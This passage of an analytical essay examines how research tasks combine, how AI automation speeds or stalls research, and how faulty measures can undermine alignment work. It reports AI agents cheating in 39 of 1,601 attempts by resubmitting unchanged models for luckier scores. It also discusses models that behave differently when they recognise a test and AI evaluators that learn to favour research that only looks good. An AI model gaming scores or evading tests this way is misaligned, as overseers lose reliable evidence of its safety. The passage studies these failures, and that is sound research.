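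But strong pairs don't all have to work on the same idea. Suppose two pairs each succeed with probability 0.81 if their approach is workable, and each approach is workable with probability one half. If both pairs follow the same approach, the chance of at least one success is 0.48. If they follow independent approaches, it is 0.65. A large group of strong researchers could lose this advantage if its members all came to share the same assumptions.

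Mentoring can justify mixed teams even though they reduce current output. In the first example, mixed pairs produce 0.09 less per round of projects than pairs of researchers with similar ability. If the two weaker researchers improve from 0.6 to 0.7 during one mixed round, pairing researchers of similar ability in the next round will produce 1.30 instead of 1.17. This gain of 0.13 exceeds the 0.09 lost. An improvement to about 0.67 would be enough to make up the loss in that round.

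Working near a star does not guarantee that people learn, though. *Need Superstar Employees on Your Team?* (Haden, 2021) reports a study which found that a creative star at the centre of a team's work directly made the team more creative, but also reduced the other members' learning, which made the team less creative. A group that hires a star as a mentor may therefore need to set aside time for teaching.

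Groups also have to know who is strong. Suppose half the researchers in a large pool have a quality of 0.9 and half have 0.6, and a hiring test classifies 80 percent of each type correctly. Pairing people by test result then achieves only 36 percent of the gain over random pairing that perfect sorting would. Classification errors reduce the gain quickly because both members of a pair have to be classified correctly.

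Individual records may also be a poor guide to how someone will do in a team. Xu, Hu and colleagues found that the real-estate agents who did best alone often did worse in teams, and that pairing two of them was not the best choice. Teams worked best when their members were moderately different. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Right Team Can Outshine Star Power* describes a similar finding for research, based on more than 500 projects at a leading university. The most successful teams were those in which neither the star nor the less well-known colleagues dominated.

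Alignment researchers work at AI companies, independent non-profits, government institutes and universities. If the strongest are concentrated in a few of these places, that alone doesn't show that their work follows the O-ring model. Compute, access to unreleased models, good pay or a prestigious employer could attract them even if their contributions simply added up. They may also want to learn from one another. Collins argues that modern growth comes mainly from great ideas and not from avoiding mistakes, and that innovative people can benefit greatly from being together. That benefit would also produce clusters of talent, but a weak colleague would do much less harm than in Kremer's model.

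Hiring decisions are just as ambiguous. An alignment group that rejects good applicants while a position stays open may, like Kremer's construction company, be looking for someone who matches its current members, or it may lack the money or people to supervise a new member. Better evidence would come from following researchers as their colleagues change, as Freund did with German workers, and checking whether strong researchers gain more from good colleagues than weaker ones do. This would require a measure of research quality that does not depend on the group's reputation, and probably more job changes than a small field can provide.

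## What happens when AI does some of the research tasks

AI systems can do some of the tasks in a research project while people do the rest. How much this speeds up the research depends on how the tasks combine, as it does when a team hires a strong researcher.

### The speed of a half-automated project

Benjamin Jones models research as a large number of tasks, which either people or machines perform. Machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Bottlenecks are stronger when the exponent ρ is lower.

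Suppose AI makes half of a project's tasks ten times as productive and nobody moves any effort between tasks. If every task had an output of 1 before, half now have an output of 10. Under the harmonic mean rule, the project goes 2/(1/10 + 1/1), or about 1.8, times as fast. The table gives the results for other rules.

| How the tasks combine | AI 10 times as productive | AI 100 times as productive | AI infinitely productive |
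|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Harmonic mean, with the budget reallocated | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Geometric mean | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.5 | 50.5 | no limit |

The harmonic mean describes work that people do in sequence. If half of a year-long project is spent on tasks AI can do, the other half still takes six months, however fast the AI is. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

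In the third row, the team can move its budget between tasks, as in Jones's model. Under the harmonic mean, the best share of the budget for the tasks AI does falls from 50 to 24 percent when AI becomes ten times as productive. Under the arithmetic mean, the team should spend its whole budget on those tasks.

Reallocating money to the scarce work helps only if the money buys more of that work. More money can realistically buy more data labelling. But Kremer's objection to efficiency units, that quantity can't substitute for quality, applies to choosing a research question, because two mediocre choices don't add up to a good one.

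In this model, widening the range of tasks AI can do helps more than continuing to improve it at the same tasks. Jones starts from research in which machines account for a third of spending, roughly the non-labour share in US research and development. With a ρ of −1, making all these machines infinitely productive would speed up progress 2.25-fold. The limit is 1.44-fold if AI can do only half of what the machines do, because it can't replace a telescope or a building. If all the machines were infinitely productive and also took over a quarter of the human tasks, progress could be 4 times as fast, and if they took over 90 percent, 225 times. Jones defines transformative AI as a tenfold acceleration, which would require even infinitely productive AI to take over about half of the human tasks.

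These figures depend heavily on ρ. Jones's main evidence for a value near −1 is his study with Ahmadpoor of papers and patents. That study measured how authors' contributions combine rather than how tasks combine, and it may have put ρ too low.

He also points out that a computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if matrix inversion had a weight of one percent in economics, cutting its time from fifty years to a minute would raise output by only 19 percent, even under a geometric mean.

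Jones proposes measuring ρ directly, by varying how well each task in a research benchmark is done and recording the effect on the final result. Most benchmarks instead report the percentage of questions an AI system answers correctly. This is an arithmetic mean, which can overstate performance when one badly done task spoils the whole result. A system that scores 100 percent on half the tasks and 20 percent on the other half has an arithmetic mean of 60 percent but a harmonic mean of about 33 percent.

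### Using the freed time on other tasks

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) uses Kremer's assumption that task qualities multiply. In the model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and can do them better.

Suppose a project has three tasks, and its output is the product of their qualities. The quality of each task equals the share of her time that the researcher spends on it. If she divides her time equally, each task has a quality of 0.333 and output is 0.333³, or 0.037. A machine with a quality of 0.3 then takes over one task. It is slightly worse than she was, so output would fall to 0.033 if she changed nothing else. But she can now spend half her time on each of the other two tasks, which raises output to 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075, about twice the original level. The machine is worth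 using as long as its quality exceeds 0.148, which is less than half of hers at that task.

Automating one task also changes the value of automating the next. With a second machine of the same quality, the researcher can spend all her time on the last task, and output rises to 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.09. If a machine takes over that task too, output falls to 0.027. A machine of quality 0.2 would be worth using for one task but not for two.

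Gans and Goldfarb show that it can also be best to automate several tasks at once or none at all. This could happen when a task needs long, undivided attention. Suppose a researcher has three tasks and does each at a quality of 0.5 with a third of her time, 0.55 with half of it and 1 with all of it. Without machines, output is the product of the three qualities, 0.125. Automating one task at a quality of 0.4 lowers output to 0.121, but automating two raises it to 0.16. A team that tried one machine at a time would reject both.

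Partial automation can also raise workers' income, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. In the first example, if the researcher gets 0.1 better at one of their tasks, output rises by 0.011 before automation and by 0.015 after it. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that forecasts based on the average share of a job's tasks that AI could do will overstate job losses.

The gain depends on what the researcher does with the freed time. If she keeps to her old pace and takes on 50 percent more projects, total output is 0.05 instead of 0.075. If supervising the AI takes 30 percent of her time without improving its work, the gain disappears.

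### Where people have to check

The need for checking can also change which tasks AI should do. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who chooses a question, fetches the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the three middle steps in a row, which the paper calls a chain, the data scientist checks only the draft. Adding a step to a chain makes it more likely to fail but doesn't require another check. Giving that step to a person breaks the chain, so someone also has to check the AI's work before it.

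Suppose AI succeeds at the three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. A person takes one hour to check its output, whether that covers one step or all three, and if the output is wrong, the AI starts again without using any of the person's time. A person can do the middle step by hand in one hour, which is faster than using AI for that step alone, because that would take an average of 1/0.6 = 1.7 hours of checking. But if a person does the middle step, someone must check the first and last steps separately, which takes an average of 2/0.9 = 2.2 hours and brings the total to 3.2. If AI does all three steps, the chain succeeds with probability 0.486 and takes an average of 1/0.486 = 2.1 hours of checking. The team should therefore give AI the middle step too, even though a person is faster at that step alone.

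This is true only while AI succeeds at the middle step more than about 38 percent of the time. A small improvement that raises the success rate past this threshold changes who does the step and removes a checkpoint, while an improvement of the same size from 10 to 20 percent changes nothing. Demirer and colleagues therefore argue that better AI may have little effect for a while and then cause a sudden reorganisation.

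One test of the model used data on which tasks people give to Anthropic's AI. The order of the steps came from practitioners' records for some business processes and from a language model for other occupations. The steps AI did were next to each other far more often than chance would predict, and AI was more likely to do a given step in workflows where it also did the neighbouring steps. Where the steps suited to AI were scattered, AI did a smaller share of the work. These results fit the model, but the data cover ordinary jobs and don't show whether the final checks caught the errors.

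That is the most doubtful part for research. A well-written report can rest on a faulty dataset, and someone who reads only the report may not notice. Suppose the final check in the example catches every failure in the first and last steps but none in the middle one. The team then accepts a result after an average of 1.2 hours instead of 2.1, but 40 percent of the results it accepts are wrong. A team that recorded only its speed would mistake the worse check for an improvement.

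### Weak links in producing ideas

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the idea of bottlenecks to the whole economy. In its model, people and machines produce both goods and new ideas by completing many complementary tasks (σ is below 1), which the paper calls weak links.

Their estimates for the past also suggest that widening the range of automated tasks matters most. They calculate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even if machines had improved just as fast.

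In the model of future growth, automation produces more ideas, and ideas make more automation possible. If AI continues the general historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060, because machines must first be able to do the last remaining tasks.

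Jones and Tonetti mark the paper as preliminary. They assume that σ is below 1, citing supporting evidence. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to judge which tasks businesses had automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

The essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticises an earlier version of the model for treating innovation as general progress that affects all tasks, when companies have strong reasons to direct research at whatever limits them most. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it has no separate loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. The essay adds that decades of data may be a poor guide if AI changes how scientists find and combine ideas.

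Directing research at the weakest tasks matters a great deal under a harmonic mean. Making half the tasks ten times as productive gives 1.8 times the output, while making all of them 3.2 times as productive gives 3.2 times the output, even though the geometric mean of the improvements is the same. But incentives to improve a weak task only help if researchers know how to improve it. If nobody knows how to automate choosing a good hypothesis, spending more on it may achieve little.

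Weak links may also make AI more dangerous. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that they slow AI's benefits because AI has to improve almost every link, while someone who wants to cause harm only has to break one.

### Whether compute limits AI research

Compute may be a bottleneck in AI research even if AI can do all the researchers' work. Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58 between labour and raw compute, but about zero between labour and near-full-scale experiments. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

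c A^φ F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute and L is labour, including the work of AI systems. F combines compute and labour with elasticity σ, and c is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress, and λ allows for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel.

Once AI can replace researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the algorithms further. If σ is above 1, growth is explosive when φ + λ exceeds 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute limits F, and growth is explosive only if φ alone exceeds 1. They find a φ above 1 implausible, because human researchers could then have caused explosive growth without AI.

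The two estimates disagree because computations became cheaper relative to wages while near-full-scale experiments became more expensive. The shift in spending towards compute therefore looks like a switch to the cheaper input if compute is priced per computation, but like paying more for something labour could not replace if it is priced per near-full-scale experiment.

Whitfill and Wu assume a fixed ratio of research compute to training compute, so their estimate for experiments depends on how staff numbers changed with prices, not on observed changes in the number of experiments. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that researchers can't reduce the number of experiments they need by thinking harder.

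The estimate for raw compute has problems too. When Whitfill and Wu used only data from DeepMind, their results were similar to those from the full data, at 2.30 for raw compute and −0.01 for the other version. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate for raw compute fell to 0.89, below the boundary at 1.

Much may depend on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from an experiment one thousandth the size of the full model, the same compute can run a thousand times as many experiments. A constant saving like this would not change Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an intelligence explosion, but the compute constraint would loosen if AI kept getting better at learning from small experiments. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), it is unclear whether experiments must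 grow along with the largest models. The paper also cites work by Davidson and colleagues in which hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, each technological advance lets AI do more research with the same compute and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Making AI more efficient overcomes the human bottleneck only if that share also shrinks. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it can't show whether experiment compute would become the next limit.

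### Open-ended research by AI agents

A test from August 2026 found a large gap between the research tasks AI agents could do and those they could not. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect changes in the data given to a model that works on tables.

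An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the AI model and further credits for experiments. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents completed all the engineering without help, apart from one bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. In an earlier survey, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Yet the original authors clearly rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled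 on an approach after five.

This fits Benjamin Jones's emphasis on the share of tasks AI can do. Faster engineering would not have fixed either paper. The worker in Gans and Goldfarb's model puts freed time into the remaining tasks, but the agents did not use their spare resources this way. Each finished with more than half of its budget for the AI model unspent. Freed time improves the remaining tasks only if someone recognises which of them need it.

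AI review didn't solve the problem either. The agents had AI reviewers assess their drafts, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the reviewers listed the fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Redoing the work gained the agents little because they kept returning to the same weak design. It is also unclear whether the AI reviewers could recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been equally accurate.

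Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw almost all the same failures. Different models may therefore share causes of failure, which would make one a poor backup for another. The evidence is limited because it comes from two research questions, and because the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

The original authors found a few minor results in the rejected papers interesting, including one from the agent studying personas. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave more broadly. The agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect. When readers can use part of a failed project, research is less like a strict O-ring process than a conference's accept-or-reject decisions make it look.

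Agents do much better when a program can score their results. Kirgis and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues in which AI agents outperformed a human baseline at using weaker models to train stronger ones, a problem that alignment researchers study. AI could therefore greatly speed up some alignment research but do little for questions where the hard part is deciding what would count as evidence.

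### Human review of AI-written code

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company where AI sped up one stage of work and people still did much of the next. They followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of code changes they completed. The average number of changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. After allowing for factors that affected the whole company, they attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI.

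| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total code changes (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing code (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

If human review had been a strict bottleneck, total output could have grown only 1.5-fold unless reviewers worked faster. It grew 3.1-fold because the company let AI systems review much of the code and because people approved more changes without comment. On these figures, the number of changes with written comments from a person rose about 1.7-fold, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

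The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but reversals can miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable for AI, with no limit on spending for the tools. Users will probably notice if an ordinary program fails, whereas an error in a research result can last for years because nobody depends on the result working.

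Code review has declined less in software for AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 completed code changes per quarter in public projects for AI research and development. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of changes without signs of AI use, a share that stayed nearly constant from early 2024. For changes with signs of AI use, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few very active people probably accounted for much of it.

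Human review was much rarer for a group the paper calls "fleet operators", where it fell below 30 percent. Their review rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such AI tools were in use, so part of the difference reflects who these contributors are. But their work is also reviewed much less often than it was then.

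## Does one faulty step or paper spoil other alignment research?

A fault that every reviewer misses may still do little harm, depending on which step of a project contains it and what else relies on that step. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try out 1,601 methods for training small language models out of unwanted behaviors, such as sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer because the user believes something else. Each attempt was a small alignment project with checks along the way.

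### One project, step by step

A project starts with a question, such as whether a new training method makes a model less sycophantic. If the team defines sycophancy too narrowly, as agreeing with wrong answers to quiz questions, the result will not show whether the model flatters users about their essays, even if every later step is faultless. The narrow finding is still true, so the defect makes the result less valuable but not worthless. Someone who knows how sycophancy appears in practice might notice the defect, but often only after the work is finished, when fixing it requires a new project.

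Next the team chooses a model and test questions. A model that doesn't know the right answer can't abandon it under pressure, so testing such a model measures ignorance and voids the result. Anyone can spot this by checking the model's score before training. Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark (a set of test questions with a scoring rule) only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on it, and they read about 25 questions and 25 answers from each. A few bad questions among 200 only make the score less precise. Test questions that leak into the training data are worse, because the model can then score well without changing its habit. The score will look excellent, so someone has to check the code for the leak.

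Faults in training are often quick to fix. A crash is obvious, and repeating a run took about 30 minutes on one processor. A silent bug is harder to notice. It usually makes the method work badly, so a good idea looks mediocre and nobody has a reason to test it again. If the buggy program happens to work well, the trained model really is less sycophantic, but the method described in the report isn't the one that produced the result. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues had an AI system compare the code with the written description before each run.

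A fault in measurement can invalidate every comparison in the project, however good the training was. For example, a scoring program that gives blunt answers higher scores would rate a rude model as honest. The fault may be easy to fix if the team saved the model's answers and can rescore them. But a wrong scoring rule doesn't cause a crash or strange-looking numbers, so to find the error someone has to test the rule on a case where the right result is known.

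Researchers can also misinterpret a correct score. If the user in the test is always wrong, a model that has become more truthful and a model that has become more contrary will both score higher. The data remain sound, so another researcher can correct the interpretation by adding a test in which the user is sometimes right. People who favour a rival explanation are the most likely to think of that test.

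Finally, the report can leave out a setting that others need, which lowers the result's value until someone obtains the code. It can also present the best of many runs as if it were the only one. This may make a useless method look good, and readers of the finished paper can hardly detect it. Chen and colleagues had their agents write a fixed description of each method before seeing any results, so the agents could not change their explanation afterwards.

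If all six steps of a project have a quality of 0.9 and nobody catches a fault, the project keeps 53% of its value. If people find and repair every fault in training, interpretation and reporting, only the other three steps reduce its value, and the project keeps 73%. Empirical alignment projects are probably most like an O-ring process in their choice of question, data and measure, where faults are hardest to see.

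### Two tests of a tool for reading models

Research on sparse autoencoders shows how a weak measure can undermine otherwise careful work. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list from a few items in a large dictionary of patterns, called features. A person can understand a feature that responds only to expressions of kindness, for example. Researchers hope such features will help them find dangerous tendencies inside models.

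A dictionary can contain tens of thousands of features, too many for people to read through, so researchers ask a language model to describe each feature from passages in which it is active. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. Many researchers have treated accurate predictions as evidence that the feature captures something the original model learned.

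Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to language models whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) were mostly or entirely random. They used the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. One version replaced all the parameters with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. Another kept only the trained codes for words and word fragments, and a third used the models as they were before training. They then trained autoencoders on all of these and scored 100 features from each.

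In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. In a control that gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance. The scores therefore reflect something, but not necessarily anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues suggest that it may be a pattern in language itself, which random networks preserve or even strengthen, but they leave the cause open.

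An earlier check had not revealed the problem. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and co-authors found in 2023 that the scores separated trained networks from random ones well, but those networks had only one layer. Heap and colleagues also found that random networks scored lower than trained ones when the models were small, but the gap narrowed in larger models, which matter most for safety.

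The features did differ, in that those in random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. Autoencoders may therefore find real features in trained models, but a high average score is not enough to show that they do.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) invented 3,200 features and added about 20 of them together at a time to make artificial activations. They then trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on these activations, knowing which features the autoencoders should find. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the data, but three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the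 features, almost all of them very common ones.

The fourth design, TopK, found 43 percent of the features, and 99.9 percent when all features were equally common. Heap and colleagues had mainly used TopK autoencoders, so choosing the best of these designs does not solve the problem with the scores.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models while restricting parts of each autoencoder to random or nearly random values. If the standard measures detect real features, these restricted autoencoders should score much worse than unrestricted ones.

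| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of single features at identifying a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Some of the restricted versions were less random than this comparison may suggest. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the figures in the first and last rows come from a version in which these directions could move up to 37 degrees from a random start. A direction that moves that far can reach a similarity of 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match, with a direction at right angles to its start. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed one part completely at random, the autoencoders reproduced only about 0.6 of the variation and scored about 0.6 at changing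 facts. Training therefore adds something, but the usual scores are a poor guide to how much.

Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. Any study that relied only on high scores has lost its evidence that the features were real, even if its data and statistics were perfect, but one that compared its features with a random baseline may keep its conclusion. Adding the comparison takes fairly little computing time, since training one autoencoder took about 12 hours on a single processor.

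Neither paper counts how many earlier studies have this problem. Because both examine the same tool, they show that a faulty measure can undermine several results at once, but not how often this happens in alignment research.

### When a field can ignore bad papers

Adam Mastroianni argues on his blog, Experimental History, that science can progress despite many bad papers. He calls food safety a weak-link problem, because one poisonous product can kill, and music a strong-link problem, because people listen to their favourites and ignore the rest. He considers science a strong-link problem too, because good theories last while bad ones, such as the theory that the sun circles the earth, disappear. If so, a field's output is roughly as good as its best paper. *A model of strong link science and peer review* similarly compares science to a javelin contest, where only the longest throw counts.

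Mastroianni concludes that scientists spend too much effort keeping bad work out. Peer review takes about 15,000 person-years every year, and reviewers are less likely to approve novel or risky work. If only the best papers matter, losing one of them is worse than publishing many bad ones.

His examples come from the long run. He concedes that bad ideas can waste resources, that frauds can mislead people for a time, and that finding out which ideas are better can take more than a lifetime. A reader replied that people also use science to answer many small practical questions, where the average quality of studies matters. Doctors, for instance, have to decide now whether to prescribe a drug. A company deciding whether to release an AI model is in a similar position, because it can only use the tests and findings that already exist.

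Bad papers are harmless only if people can recognise them. Suppose ten groups each propose a training method and only one method works. A test always passes the good method, and a developer picks at random from the methods that pass. If the test also passes 5 percent of the useless methods, the developer picks the good one 80 percent of the time. If it passes 30 percent of them, this falls to 32 percent.

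Later work must also not depend on the bad papers. Suppose twenty studies need a measuring tool, and each tool has a 90 percent chance of being sound. On average, 18 studies have a sound tool, whether they use separate tools or share one. With separate tools, it is almost certain that at least one study has a sound tool, but there is only a 12 percent chance that all of them do. With a shared tool, there is a 90 percent chance that all twenty do and a 10 percent chance that none does. Sharing helps if every study has to be right, but it is dangerous if the field needs at least one to be right.

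Alignment researchers share many tools. Heap and colleagues chose the Pythia models because interpretability researchers use them widely, and Korznikov and colleagues tested four standard measures. Sharing tools exposes many studies to the same fault, but it also makes faults easier to find. Both groups could use public models and existing scoring methods, and each group's check was relevant to many papers.

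Researchers can also share assumptions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this can lead to a wrong overall judgement of a system's safety and adds, in its online version, that this can happen even if no individual piece of evidence is wrong. Suppose five tests each miss a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. Someone who thinks the tests are independent will multiply these rates and get a 0.03 percent chance that all five miss it. But if they all fail whenever the model recognises that it is in a test, the true chance could be as high as 20 percent, even though each test's rate is correct.

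According to the paper, such problems will probably be worse when AI agents do the research. Agents built on the same model share its training and may make the same mistakes. If developers train agents to produce work that reviewers approve, the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that reviewers miss. These arguments are plausible, but they do not establish how large the effect is, and human researchers also share biases.

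### Research that is hard to judge

How easily people can recognise errors depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes three kinds:

- **Number-go-up research** aims to improve a clear numerical measure.
- **Normal science** includes experiments and mathematics. People can ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, makes new predictions or has a correct proof.
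- **Conceptual research** is work for which experiments and formal methods give little help, so people have to judge it by thinking about it. Philosophy and predictions about the distant future are examples.

Much alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about judging it because people have evaluated sciences such as physics and biology well. He is less confident about judging conceptual alignment research, which might include arguments about which goals a far more capable AI system would develop. Philosophers have a weaker record of reaching agreement, so Mastroianni's claim that bad ideas disappear is less convincing for conceptual research.

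Carlsmith thinks progress in empirical research could still help conceptual research. AI systems could run many experiments on how to evaluate research, such as testing whether a system trained on problems people can check stays reliable on harder ones.

A reader commenting on the essay argued that experimental science also depends on conceptual thinking. The reader had found two very different figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling molecules. Repeating the experiments would confirm both figures, but the reader thought one experiment had measured something else. The reader expected that some empirical alignment studies also do not measure what their authors think they measure. The autoencoder scores fit this prediction well.

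Carlsmith replied that his categories depend on how people can test an idea, not on the kind of thinking that produces it. Once someone suggests that an experiment measured the wrong thing, further experiments can probably settle the question. The reader answered that a person can usually check whether an AI reviewer is right that an idea is missing, but cannot easily confirm a reviewer's report that nothing is missing. This limit is serious, since a field that is good at confirming suspected errors may still leave many errors in place because nobody suspects them.

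Another reader thought that the three categories were unnecessary and that only the difficulty of checking matters. Evidence in experimental science can accumulate until even sceptics have to accept it, whereas bad ideas in philosophy can survive, and their supporters can gain senior positions and hire others who agree. Carlsmith accepted that ease of checking is what ultimately matters, but he thought that experiments and formal methods were among the main things that make checking easy.

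A third reader doubted that training on easier problems would solve this. An AI evaluator might learn to recognise research that looks good to people, whether or not it is good. Its mistakes would appear only on problems too hard for people to judge, so nobody would notice them.

### Keeping the best of many attempts

Chen and colleagues chose problems where a program can score every attempt. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results. The agents never saw the test questions, but they received a score for every model they trained. The table shows how far the best method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

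| Behaviour to reduce | Methods tried | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking) | 44 | 96% |
| Stating known falsehoods under pressure (deception) | 163 | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection) | 151 | 79% |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks) | 152 | 67% |
| Letting demographic groups affect the answer (social bias) | 170 | 60% |
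| Revealing or misusing personal information | 209 | 57% |
| Seeking power by covert or harmful means | 162 | 41% |
| Making claims the source does not support (hallucination) | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% |

The agents' score was the geometric mean of their results on three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if it made no improvement on one of them. For example, a method that closed 80 percent of the gap on three benchmarks and 5 percent on a fourth would score 0.40, compared with 0.61 under an arithmetic mean. But only the best method counted in the end, so a failed attempt wasted little besides computing time. One agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour.

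The improvements extended beyond the benchmarks the agents were optimising. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The selected methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the bad behaviour in almost all the tests in which an AI auditor talked with the model.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, slightly more than in the table, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. But the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

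Choosing the best of many attempts also favours lucky ones. If 150 methods all produced models with a 50 percent chance of answering each of 200 questions well, the best would score about 59 percent by luck alone. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. The benchmark that the agents did not know about gives some protection, because luck on one set of questions should not carry over to another.

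The scores are only weak evidence that the models kept their other abilities. The capability check could miss a fall of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points on a benchmark. Scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. With so few test questions, any one of these falls could be due to chance, but a fall in every case suggests a real loss of ability.

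Several checks could also fail together. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed suspected cases of cheating, so it could miss the same trick at all three steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge in the conversations. For power seeking and privacy, the unseen benchmark was a separate part of a benchmark the agents had optimised for, which makes it a weaker test of whether the improvement generalises.

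A good score also covers only failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a new or rare failure has no benchmark. They did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Another experiment used Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65 percent in an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But the agent had optimised its work for that audit, so the small difference doesn't show that the two models are almost equally safe in other respects.

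In earlier work on automated alignment research, Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* supports this with three case studies from Arcadia Impact. The measures the agents optimised often missed the purpose of the task. People could not easily correct this by reading the records, because a run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes and readers often formed wrong impressions.

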